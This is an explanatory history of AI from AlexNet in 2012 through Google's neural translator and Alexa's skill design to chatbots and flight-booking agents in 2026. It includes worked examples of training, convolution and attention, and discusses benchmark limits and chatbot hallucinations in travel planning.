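# How AI moved from single-purpose systems to chatbots to agents, 2012 to 2026

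## Three kinds of AI system and the ideas needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a journey. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and for decades programmers mostly wrote the rules their systems followed. Since 2012, deep learning, in which a system learns patterns from examples or practice, has largely replaced this approach. Deep learning was first used in products that each did one job. From 2020 it produced models that could do many jobs through text, and by 2026 such models were operating other software on people's behalf.

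A *single-purpose system* does one task, such as turning speech into text. A *chatbot* is a language model (a neural network that predicts the next piece of text) with further training to answer people in conversation. An *agent* pursues a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Modern versions of all three are built from neural networks.

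### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually replacing a negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and the last layer's numbers are the answer, such as a score for "house" and a score for "car". The weights make up nearly all of the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training can change. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review in *Nature*, estimate that a typical system of the time might have hundreds of millions of them. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, gives 175 billion for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020.

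Nobody could set that many weights by hand. *Training* adjusts them to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* starts at 2, so the output is 4. If the loss is half the square of the error, it starts at ½ × (4 − 6)² = 2. Raising *w* by a tiny amount would lower the loss by about four times that amount, so training raises *w* by a small fraction of four, say 0.4. The output becomes 4.8 and the loss falls to 0.72, and another round lowers it again.

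In a real network, training makes this correction to all the weights at once. The training procedure works backwards from the last layer to calculate whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with a few examples at a time until the average loss stops falling.

The result is a set of features that no engineer designed. LeCun and colleagues explain that in a network that learns from photographs, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects. Their example of a hard task is telling a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, from a white wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the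 same pose may nearly match. Before deep learning, engineers had to choose by hand which measurements would distinguish such animals.

In *supervised learning*, every training example comes with its right answer. For example, each picture in a large collection might be labelled house, car, person or pet. Engineers then measure the network on a test set of pictures that were not used in training. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions without being given the right answers, and behaviour that earns a reward, such as points in a game, becomes more likely. This is a slow way to learn. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, point out that a label from a thousand categories carries at most about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and that one rewarded trial provides even less information about the task. They add that systems trained by either method are "often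 brittle outside of the narrow domain" of their training, which largely explains why the products of the 2010s did one job each.

### Compute, chips and benchmarks

Every correction to a weight takes arithmetic. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and researchers count it in operations, such as one multiplication or one addition. Graphics processing units (*GPUs*), chips originally designed to draw video-game images, suit this work because they do many operations at once. GPUs let speech researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster, according to LeCun and colleagues.

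Shadbolt illustrates the growth in computing power with two game-playing machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11 billion operations a second. The chips behind AlphaGo, the program that the laboratory DeepMind used to beat the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, ran at 11.5 million billion, roughly a million times as fast. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ operations each, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. AlphaGo's chips would have needed about 275 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Developers finish such runs in weeks or months by using tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips together.

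A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a standard scoring method, used to compare systems. One example is the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand kinds of object. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet almost halved the error rate. A benchmark becomes less useful as leading systems approach the maximum score. By late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on a widely used set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless warns of an "evaluation gap" between test scores and usefulness in real work. Many tests cover narrow tasks, some are out of date, and some of their questions have ended up in the training data.

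### What goes in, what comes out, and who acts on it

| Kind of system | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose system | One kind of input: a photograph, a recording, a sentence | One kind of output: a label, a transcript, a translation | A person, or a program that engineers wrote for exactly that output |
| Chatbot | Almost any request in ordinary language | Text, images or speech | The person who reads or hears it |
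| Agent | A goal, and then the results of its own actions | Instructions to other software, and a report to the user | Other software, often without a person looking at each step |

The last column matters most for what can go wrong. It is also where chatbots and agents differ, since both may use the same neural network. When OpenAI first connected its chatbot ChatGPT to outside services, it explained that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", and that another process has to follow any instructions in the text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes such a process, in which the model writes a request and a program passes it to, say, a travel site. An agent has much more of this software around its model. The software provides a memory, a web browser or the use of a whole computer, and returns the result of each action to the model.

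### "I need to be in Lisbon on Friday"

Suppose a user says this sentence to a voice assistant in 2016, a chatbot in 2023 and an agent in 2026. Tests and technical descriptions from each year make it fairly clear what each would do.

In May 2016 the travel search company Kayak brought its service to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Users had to switch on the Kayak "skill" in an app and then begin each request with set words, as in "Alexa, ask KAYAK to search for hotels in Barcelona" (KAYAK, 2016). The Lisbon sentence names no skill, so Alexa probably would not have given a useful answer. A reviewer for The Points Guy tried the skill on its first day and found that the results, "if any", depended on what he asked and how he asked it (*Tracking Flights, Finding Hotels and More with Kayak and Amazon Echo*, 2016).

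The user tries again with "Alexa, ask Kayak to find flights to Lisbon on Friday." *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), Amazon's own account of the design, describes what happens next. One component turns the sound into text. Another matches the text to an "intent" from a list drawn up by the skill's developer, here a flight search, and fills in "slots", here the city and the day. Alexa sends the intent and the slots to the developer's web service, which returns text for Alexa to read aloud. The neural networks and statistical models only recognise and sort the user's words, and code written specifically for flight searches determines everything after that. In the launch-day test reported in Search Engine Land's *With help from Alexa, Kayak debuts voice-enabled travel search on Amazon Echo*, the skill gave prices but no way to book, so the worst likely mistake is that Alexa mishears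 the city and the user gets fares to somewhere else.

The chatbot of 2023 understands the sentence and replies with several fluent paragraphs about airlines, airports and where to stay, but it has no information about this Friday. National Geographic reported that the free version of ChatGPT drew on knowledge that ended in September 2021. In News Tribune's *Can ChatGPT plan your summer vacation?* (2023), a writer asked it for airfares and could not confirm the offers on the carrier's website.

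Waller (2023), an editor at The Points Guy, did go to Lisbon on ChatGPT's advice. He asked where to see magic shows, and the chatbot recommended the Magic Palace, "a renowned venue", and gave a Portuguese name for it. When he asked for more detail, it replied that the information was "purely fictional". It also sent him to food markets he could not find, and to a real restaurant for a dish the restaurant had never served. False statements of this kind are usually called hallucinations. Glenn Fogel, the head of Booking.com, said in Axios' *AI isn't 100% ready for trip-planning just yet* (2023) that travel chatbots had "a terrible habit" of hallucinating. For the Lisbon traveller, the worst likely mistake is a flight that does not exist, in a reply that reads exactly like a correct one. It does harm only if the traveller relies on it, and the traveller could catch it by checking the airline's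 website.

By 2026 the agent can buy the ticket. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that the agent from Fogel's own company books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. On 12 November 2026, the travel-technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms announced a demonstration of an agent buying an airline ticket. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that the agent fetched live offers from an airline, and the user checked the flight and fare in a chat and approved that booking at that price. Mastercard's system tied the approval to the payment, which would have stopped if the two had not matched. The agent never received the card number. The airline's own systems then issued the ticket. The companies did not disclose the airline, the price or a date for a public launch.

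The Lisbon sentence leaves out the departure city, the latest acceptable arrival time, the return and the budget, so an agent has to ask about these or guess. The approval step in the demonstration guards against an agent that buys something the user did not agree to, but a user in a hurry can still approve a flight that lands on Friday evening for a meeting at noon. The worst likely mistake is therefore a paid ticket, perhaps non-refundable, for the wrong journey. "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close," Travelport's technology chief, Andrew Jordan, says of a trip to New York in Mills (2026), *Seeking Value*, part of a *Newsweek* series presented by Travelport's partner Cognizant. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of such systems, that once a model can act, hallucinations can become "concrete failures rather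 than incorrect text".

A company may also block agents from using its service. A day before the Travelport announcement, *United Is Restricting AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Campbell, 2026) reported that United Airlines considered agents that book flights a security risk and a possible breach of US aviation rules. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) calls the restriction a ban on agents booking for customers.

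### Ten dates, and why the periods overlap

- **2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- **October 2015:** AlphaGo beats the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil.
- **Late 2016:** Google Translate begins to switch to neural networks.
- **2017:** Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models.
- **2020:** OpenAI announces GPT-3, one language model for many tasks.
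- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI begins connecting ChatGPT to outside services.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.
- **July 2025:** Two companies' models reach gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad.
- **November 2026:** An agent searches for, books and pays for a flight in a live demonstration.

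The three kinds of system overlap, and they did not arrive strictly in the order listed. AlphaGo, which came seven years before ChatGPT, was an agent by the definition above because it made a move, received its opponent's reply and chose its next move. DeepMind had trained agents to play arcade games even earlier. AlphaGo was also a single-purpose system, since it could only play Go. In the history that Arunkumar and colleagues give, recent agents differ from these earlier ones because they use a language model, which applies knowledge from its training text to tasks for which nobody trained it specifically.

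Single-purpose systems have remained in wide use since chatbots arrived. In 2022 Shadbolt listed voice recognition, identification by face or fingerprint, medical diagnosis and the choice of what to show people online as examples. A traveller who unlocks her phone with her face to ask an agent about Lisbon uses a single-purpose system before she uses the agent.

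## The 2012 image-recognition result and why it worked

AlexNet won the third ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in naming what a photograph shows. For 2012 the organisers supplied 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories and withheld the labels of another 100,000 for the test. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had about 20,000 pictures in 20 categories.

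*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the image collection. For each category, they queried image search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture matched the category. Confirming a picture as "Burmese cat" took more votes than confirming it as "cat". When the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels.

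Each photograph has one official label, but a picture labelled "beagle" may also show a bookcase, which is another category. The contest therefore allowed five answers per picture. *Top-5 error* is the share of pictures for which none of the five answers matches the official label, while *top-1 error* is based on only the first answer. The task is hard even with five answers because 120 of the categories are dog breeds.

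Before 2012 the leading teams designed their features by hand. The 2010 winner, from the electronics company NEC, used SIFT, a formula that summarises the directions in which brightness changes around a point in the picture. Software combined many of these summaries into one long list of numbers, and a fairly simple classifier learned from the labelled examples which lists went with which category. NEC's top-5 error was 28.2%. A team from Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8% by combining the summaries in a more elaborate way.

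Most vision researchers thought this was the only way to do it. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. The objection was that such a paper gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

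### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet's input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network turns these into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category, using eight layers with about 60 million parameters in total.

The first five layers are *convolutional*. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each stop it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 might slide along a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90. At the first stop the sum is −10 + 0 + 10 = 0. One pixel further on, the sum is −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, because the filter now lies across the edge between dark and light. The same three weights would detect that edge anywhere in the row.

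A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a *fully connected* layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights. The filters move four pixels at a time and stop at 55 × 55 positions, which gives 290,400 outputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need 150,528 × 290,400 weights, or about 43.7 billion. Part of the saving comes from connecting each output only to nearby pixels, so that it depends on 363 numbers instead of 150,528. The rest comes from using the same weights at all 3,025 positions. This assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting everywhere, which is mostly true of photographs.

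After training, some of the 96 filters responded to edges at various angles and others to blobs of colour.

Each unit then replaces a negative sum with zero, which makes it a *rectified linear unit*. Many earlier networks used S-shaped curves instead. These flatten out for large sums, so changing a weight there hardly alters the output, which slows training. In a trial on a small four-layer network, Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the same training error six times faster with rectified units. They say they could not otherwise have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet.

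*Pooling* shrinks the grids of outputs. After three of the convolutional layers, AlexNet keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 block, moving two steps at a time, which turns a 55 × 55 grid into a 27 × 27 one. If an edge shifts by a pixel, the largest value in the block often stays the same, so the later layers depend less on the edge's exact position. The later layers' filters also work on smaller grids, so each of their outputs reflects a larger part of the photograph.

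The last three layers are fully connected and hold most of the weights. The filter sizes in the paper imply that the five convolutional layers together have about 2.3 million weights, under 4% of the total. But removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points.

The network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs, so the main danger was *overfitting*, in which a network fits accidental details of its training pictures and then does badly on new ones. Each label carried about ten bits of information, so all the labels together gave roughly 12 million bits for setting 60 million parameters. The team reduced overfitting in two main ways.

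One technique was to train the network on altered copies of the photographs. The software cut random 224 × 224 patches from pictures of 256 × 256 pixels and also used their mirror images, which gave 2,048 versions of every picture. It also shifted the colours slightly, much as a change in lighting would. The versions are so alike that they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

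The other remedy was *dropout*. During training, the software sets the output of each unit in two of the fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half, making a new random selection for every picture. Since any unit may be missing, training favours features that are useful in combination with many others, rather than only with particular ones. At test time, the software uses all the units and halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

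The team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The whole network did not fit on one GPU, so they put half of the filters on each, and the GPUs exchanged results only at certain layers. Ninety passes through the training photographs took five to six days.

### What the 15.3% consisted of

The team's best entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The winning team had first trained two of its seven networks on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures in about 22,000 categories.

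| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network, contest data only | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged, contest data only | 16.4% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them first trained on the larger collection | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, several classifiers averaged | 26.2% |

The single-network figure comes from a separate set of 50,000 pictures, but the team's error rates on that set and the test set differed by no more than about 0.1 points. One network therefore accounts for 8 of the 10.9 points between first and second place, averaging five networks for another 1.8, and adding the two networks with extra training for the remaining 1.1. The fairest comparison is probably 16.4% against 26.2%, which is still a very large margin, since the runner-up also averaged several classifiers and had only the contest's data.

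### How new was it?

The result looks like a sudden break in the contest's figures. The best entries with hand-designed features had errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, although the organisers changed some of the categories each year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates the size of the jump. The winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and another year at that rate would have brought it to 23.4%. The 16.4% entry was seven points lower, equal to about three extra years of progress. Other ways of measuring error put the jump at four or six years. These estimates are very rough because they all rest on a trend through two points, but none reaches the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for.

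The method was also older than the result. Kunihiko Fukushima published an ancestor of the convolutional network in 1980, and Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, traces the use of GPUs for such networks to 2006. The nearest predecessor came from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss institute IDSIA. In February 2012, months before the ImageNet result, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described deep convolutional networks with pooling, trained on GPUs. The group added distorted copies of the pictures to the training and averaged the predictions of several networks. Their error on a set of German traffic signs was 0.54%, about half that of people. On small colour photographs in ten categories, they cut the best published error from 18.5% to 11.21%.

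Schmidhuber has argued ever since that AlexNet gets too much credit. In *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* he lists four contests that his group's network, DanNet, won between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and object detection in large images. In SwissCognitive's *interview with jurgen schmidhuber* (2021), he grants that AlexNet had rectified units and dropout, which DanNet lacked, but says they "are not really required to win vision contests".

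He is right about most of the parts. Krizhevsky and colleagues call their two-GPU design "somewhat similar" to an earlier one by Cireşan. Even the amount of data was not entirely new. The Swiss group had trained on about 939,000 examples of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, nearly as many pictures as ImageNet's and more categories. But those pictures were 48 pixels square, and each showed a single character on a plain background. AlexNet's input had about 22 times as many pixels and came from ordinary photographs, with clutter, odd angles and objects half out of view. It is hard to know whether DanNet would have done as well on those photographs in 2012.

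Deep neural networks had also improved speech recognition. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes work by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The standard systems used a statistical model to measure how well a short stretch of sound matched each part of a word. The groups replaced this model with a deep neural network, which worked well on five tasks with large vocabularies and in some cases beat the best earlier systems by a wide margin. These networks were first trained without labels, whereas AlexNet started with random weights and learned only from labelled pictures.

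Deep learning was already winning in several places by the autumn of 2012, and the ImageNet contest was where vision researchers could no longer explain it away. In *Ten years after ImageNet*, Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2023) give the two usual reasons why a method from previous decades won, which are a very large labelled collection and GPUs that could process it in a reasonable time. The AlexNet team put the data first, calling ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" in their 2017 epilogue. The Swiss results also fit this explanation, since DanNet had the GPUs and most of the techniques, but its best-known results were on smaller images.

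### From 16% to under 4% in three years

Contestants switched to deep convolutional networks almost at once. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Among entries that used only the contest's data, the winning error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu put such networks into their products, and Google bought the company that AlexNet's three creators had founded.

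The 2015 winner, from Microsoft, had an error of 3.57% with a group of networks up to 152 layers deep. Depth on that scale had not worked before. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that an ordinary network of 34 layers did worse than one of 18, even on its own training pictures. The extra layers could have avoided this by passing their input along unchanged, but training evidently had trouble finding that solution. The team therefore added shortcuts that carry a block's input *x* around its layers and add it to their output F(*x*). The block outputs F(*x*) + *x*, so its layers only have to learn the change F(*x*). If no change is needed, training can push the weights towards zero. With the shortcuts, the top-1 error of the 34-layer network fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, and it beat the 18-layer one. He and colleagues used rectified units but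 no dropout, which supports half of Schmidhuber's point about what a vision contest requires.

By then several groups had results better than a person's. *Batch Normalization* (2015), for example, reports an error of 4.82% and compares it with the estimated accuracy of human raters. That estimate, an error of 5.1%, comes from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error of 12.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues report that more than a third of the first person's mistakes were over fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from forgetting that a category existed. The winning network of 2014 was better at breeds but worse with pictures altered by photo filters and with small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower. None of the person's mistakes came from an object being small or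 thin. A score below 5.1% is therefore good evidence of skill at sorting pictures into this particular list of categories, but much weaker evidence of an ability to see in general.

### A thousand possible answers

The list also limits what such a network can answer. It includes the gazelle and the impala but not the giraffe. Given a photograph of a giraffe, AlexNet still divides its probability among the 1,000 categories, because its last layer has 1,000 outputs that always add up to 1. Its top answer might be "gazelle", and none of its top five answers can be right. It has no output for "something else", for the number of animals in the picture or for what they are doing.

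To add a giraffe category, engineers need labelled photographs of giraffes and another round of training. This usually takes less work than starting again, because the features in the earlier layers remain useful. The AlexNet team similarly took the two networks that had learned the larger collection's 22,000 categories and trained them further on the contest's photographs. Afterwards, those networks too could name only the contest's 1,000 categories.

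## How deep learning ran Google Translate and Alexa

AlexNet chose its answers from a list of 1,000 labels. No list can hold every possible translation, so a translation program has to build each one from smaller parts. Google Translate originally built its translations from phrases, chosen partly by how often they appeared in existing translations. In 2016, Google began to replace that method with a neural network. Alexa, which Amazon launched with its Echo speaker in November 2014, worked more like AlexNet, turning each spoken request into a series of choices from short lists.

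### Translation from counted phrases

In April 2006, when Google put its first statistical translator online, most commercial systems used vocabularies and grammars that linguists had written. Google's system learned from billions of words of text instead, as Och explained in *Statistical machine translation live* (2006). Some of this text was in the target language only, and the rest was paired with human translations.

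*Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes a system that learns to translate phrases from a large set of translated sentences. The system first estimates which words correspond in each sentence and its translation. It then collects short runs of words that match a run in the other language, and counts how often each pair occurs. It can learn, for example, that the German "es gibt", literally "it gives", means "there is". To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into short runs, looks up candidate translations for each and tries them in different orders. It scores each attempt by how often its phrase pairs occurred in the translated sentences, how far the phrases have moved, and how common the resulting word sequence is in the target language, judged three words at a time.

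A three-word window is too short to check some grammar. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) includes the test sentence "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry." A phrase-based system from the University of Edinburgh began its French version with "Elle a été repéré", which should end in the feminine "repérée" to agree with "Elle" (she). A three-word window cannot catch this mistake because it covers only "a été repéré", and "Elle" is one word further back. The Edinburgh system was more elaborate than the 2003 design, but it also assembled sentences from fragments.

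### Encoder, decoder and attention

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) replaced the phrase counts with two *recurrent* networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running set of numbers after each word. The first network, the *encoder*, turned an English sentence into 8,000 numbers. The second, the *decoder*, started from those numbers and produced a French sentence word by word. Averaging the predictions of five such pairs gave a score of 34.8 on an English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The test used BLEU, an automatic measure of how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

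The encoder had to turn every sentence, short or long, into a list of numbers of the same length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. Their own network of this type did much worse on long sentences. In one about a doctor's right to admit patients, it translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "en fonction de son état de santé" ("depending on his state of health"). Sutskever and colleagues had little trouble with long sentences, but only after they reversed the order of the English words, which put the start of the English sentence close to the start of the French one.

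Bahdanau and colleagues solved the problem with *attention*. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers, or vector, for every word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder calculates a weighted average of these vectors, giving the most weight to the words that matter most for that step. When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", the average could include both English words, which helps because the French form of "the" depends on the noun after it. Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 in otherwise similar networks. The 2017 transformer uses a different form of attention.

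### The dog walker in Google's 2016 system

Google's neural system combined these ideas in a much deeper network. It first splits the sentence into *wordpieces*, keeping common words such as "seat" whole and breaking up rarer ones, for example "feud" into "fe" and "ud". About 32,000 pieces, shared between the two languages, are enough to spell almost anything. Earlier neural translators had a fixed list of words. The surname of Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member, wasn't on the list used by Sutskever and colleagues, so their system replaced it with a marker for unknown words.

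The pieces of the dog-walker sentence then pass through an encoder with eight layers. The bottom layer processes the sentence in both directions, so the vector for "spotted" reflects both "She" before it and "quarry" after it. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent networks worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly with more than eight. They therefore added shortcuts around the layers, like those that had let image networks grow to 152 layers.

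Suppose the decoder has already produced "Elle a été". A small network scores each English piece for its relevance to the next step. For simplicity, assume there are only three pieces, with scores of 2 for "spotted", 1 for "She" and 0 for "quarry". The system raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum, 11.11, to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted average of the three pieces' vectors goes to all eight layers of the decoder. The decoder's last step gives a probability for each of the 32,000 pieces.

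Because the decoder's calculation also includes the pieces it has already produced, "Elle" can raise the probability of the feminine "repérée". The probability of a whole translation *Y* of a sentence *X* is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*y*₁ | *X*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *X*) × …

If "Elle" has a probability of 0.9, "a" 0.8, "été" 0.9 and "repérée" 0.5, the product so far is 0.324. The most likely first piece does not always lead to the most likely sentence, so the software typically keeps 8 to 12 partial translations, extends each one and drops the least likely.

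Multiplying the probabilities also tends to give shorter translations higher scores. If every piece had a probability of 0.8, a translation of ten pieces would score 0.11 and one of 17 pieces only 0.02, so the program might leave out the quarry. Google's scoring formula therefore corrects for length and penalises a translation if some source pieces received little attention. The two corrections raised BLEU on a set of practice sentences from 30.3 to 31.4.

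The system's French version correctly uses "repérée" but continues with "par un traîneau à chiens", which means that a dog sled spotted the woman. Human raters gave it 2 points out of 6. They gave the phrase-based version 6 despite its missing ending, though Wu and colleagues disagree with that rating. The neural mistake is arguably worse for a reader who knows no English, because the grammar gives no sign of it.

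All of this was supervised learning. Training raised the probability the model assigned to each piece of a human translation, given the source sentence and the pieces before it. For the public English-to-French test, the team used 36 million sentence pairs, and training a basic model took about six days on 96 GPUs. Google's own datasets were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

### What "60% fewer errors" measured

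Google based its headline result on ratings by people fluent in both languages. For each of six translation directions, they scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool* reports that the raters did not know where each translation came from.

| Direction | Phrase-based system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
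|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%. That percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not a count of errors. Measured against a perfect score of 6, a harsh standard that the human translators did not reach either, the shortfall fell by between 25% and 49%. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the measure used, but the average score clearly rose in all six directions.

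The test used isolated and fairly simple sentences, and Wu and colleagues left longer passages and especially hard cases for later work. In *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Le and Schuster (2016) announced on 27 September 2016 that the system now handled all of Google Translate's Chinese-to-English requests, about 18 million a day. Chinese to English had received the lowest ratings in the test. They acknowledged that the system still dropped words, mistranslated names and translated sentences without using the surrounding paragraph. Speed had been another obstacle to releasing a neural translator. Google's own chips, using weights rounded to 8 bits, translated 6,003 test sentences in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors.

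### A better BLEU score and no better translations

Ordinary training rewards the network for matching a human translation piece by piece, but researchers compared finished systems by their BLEU scores. Wu and colleagues therefore tried training the network to raise a similar score that works better on single sentences. After the ordinary training, they had the network produce 15 translations of a sentence and used reinforcement learning to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

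| English-to-French system | BLEU | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, ordinary training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with added training for the score | 41.16 | 4.44 |

The extra training raised BLEU by 0.81 points but did not improve the human rating. With only 500 rated sentences, a difference of 0.02 in the human rating means very little, and the test could have missed a small real improvement. BLEU was also a reasonable guide to the much larger difference between the phrase-based and neural systems. Still, the result made Wu and colleagues doubt that the training improved anything except BLEU, and they did not use it on the models in the six-direction comparison.

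### One command through Alexa

Kumar and colleagues explain Alexa's design with the example of a horoscope skill. Suppose its developer names it Star Signs and a user says, "Alexa, ask Star Signs what will the horoscope for Leo be on Friday."

The Echo itself does only the first step, detecting the *wake word*, "Alexa". It has to do this continuously on a cheap chip, so it uses a tiny neural network. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports that the model for another wake word, "Computer", took up less than 2 megabytes and used about half of a 1-gigahertz processor's time. The speaker sends audio to Amazon only after it detects the word. Making the detector stricter reduces how often ordinary conversation triggers it, but also makes it miss more real requests. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification* lists "Alex", "Alexis" and "election" as possible false triggers. A larger system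 in Amazon's data centres checks the recording again and can make the device stop sending audio.

Next, speech recognition in the data centre turns the rest of the sound into text and detects when the user has finished speaking. It combines a model of speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences. Once the user has named Star Signs, the system also uses word sequences from that service's examples, which should make "Leo" easier to recognise.

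The language-understanding software then reduces the sentence to an intent, GetHoroscope, and two slots, Sign (Leo) and Date (Friday). Kumar and colleagues compare this to a function call in a computer program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. Alexa sends the call to the skill's web service, which might look up Leo in a table of twelve horoscopes. Speech-synthesis software at Amazon then turns the reply into the voice the user hears.

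Deep learning did more for Alexa's speech recognition than for its language understanding. Deep networks detected the wake word and were already standard in speech recognition. But *A Re-ranker Scheme for Integrating Large Scale NLU models* (Su, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes an Alexa system that identified a user's intent with a much simpler classifier, which added up weights for the words and short phrases in the request. According to *Error Detection in Large-Scale Natural Language Understanding Systems Using Transformer Models* (2021), most large assistants still combined rules with such simple models to respond quickly.

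### How outside developers taught Alexa new intents

Amazon's language specialists could not keep up with the demand for new voice features, so the company created the Alexa Skills Kit, which let other software teams add their own, first inside Amazon and then outside it. By November 2017, Alexa had more than 25,000 of these features, called skills.

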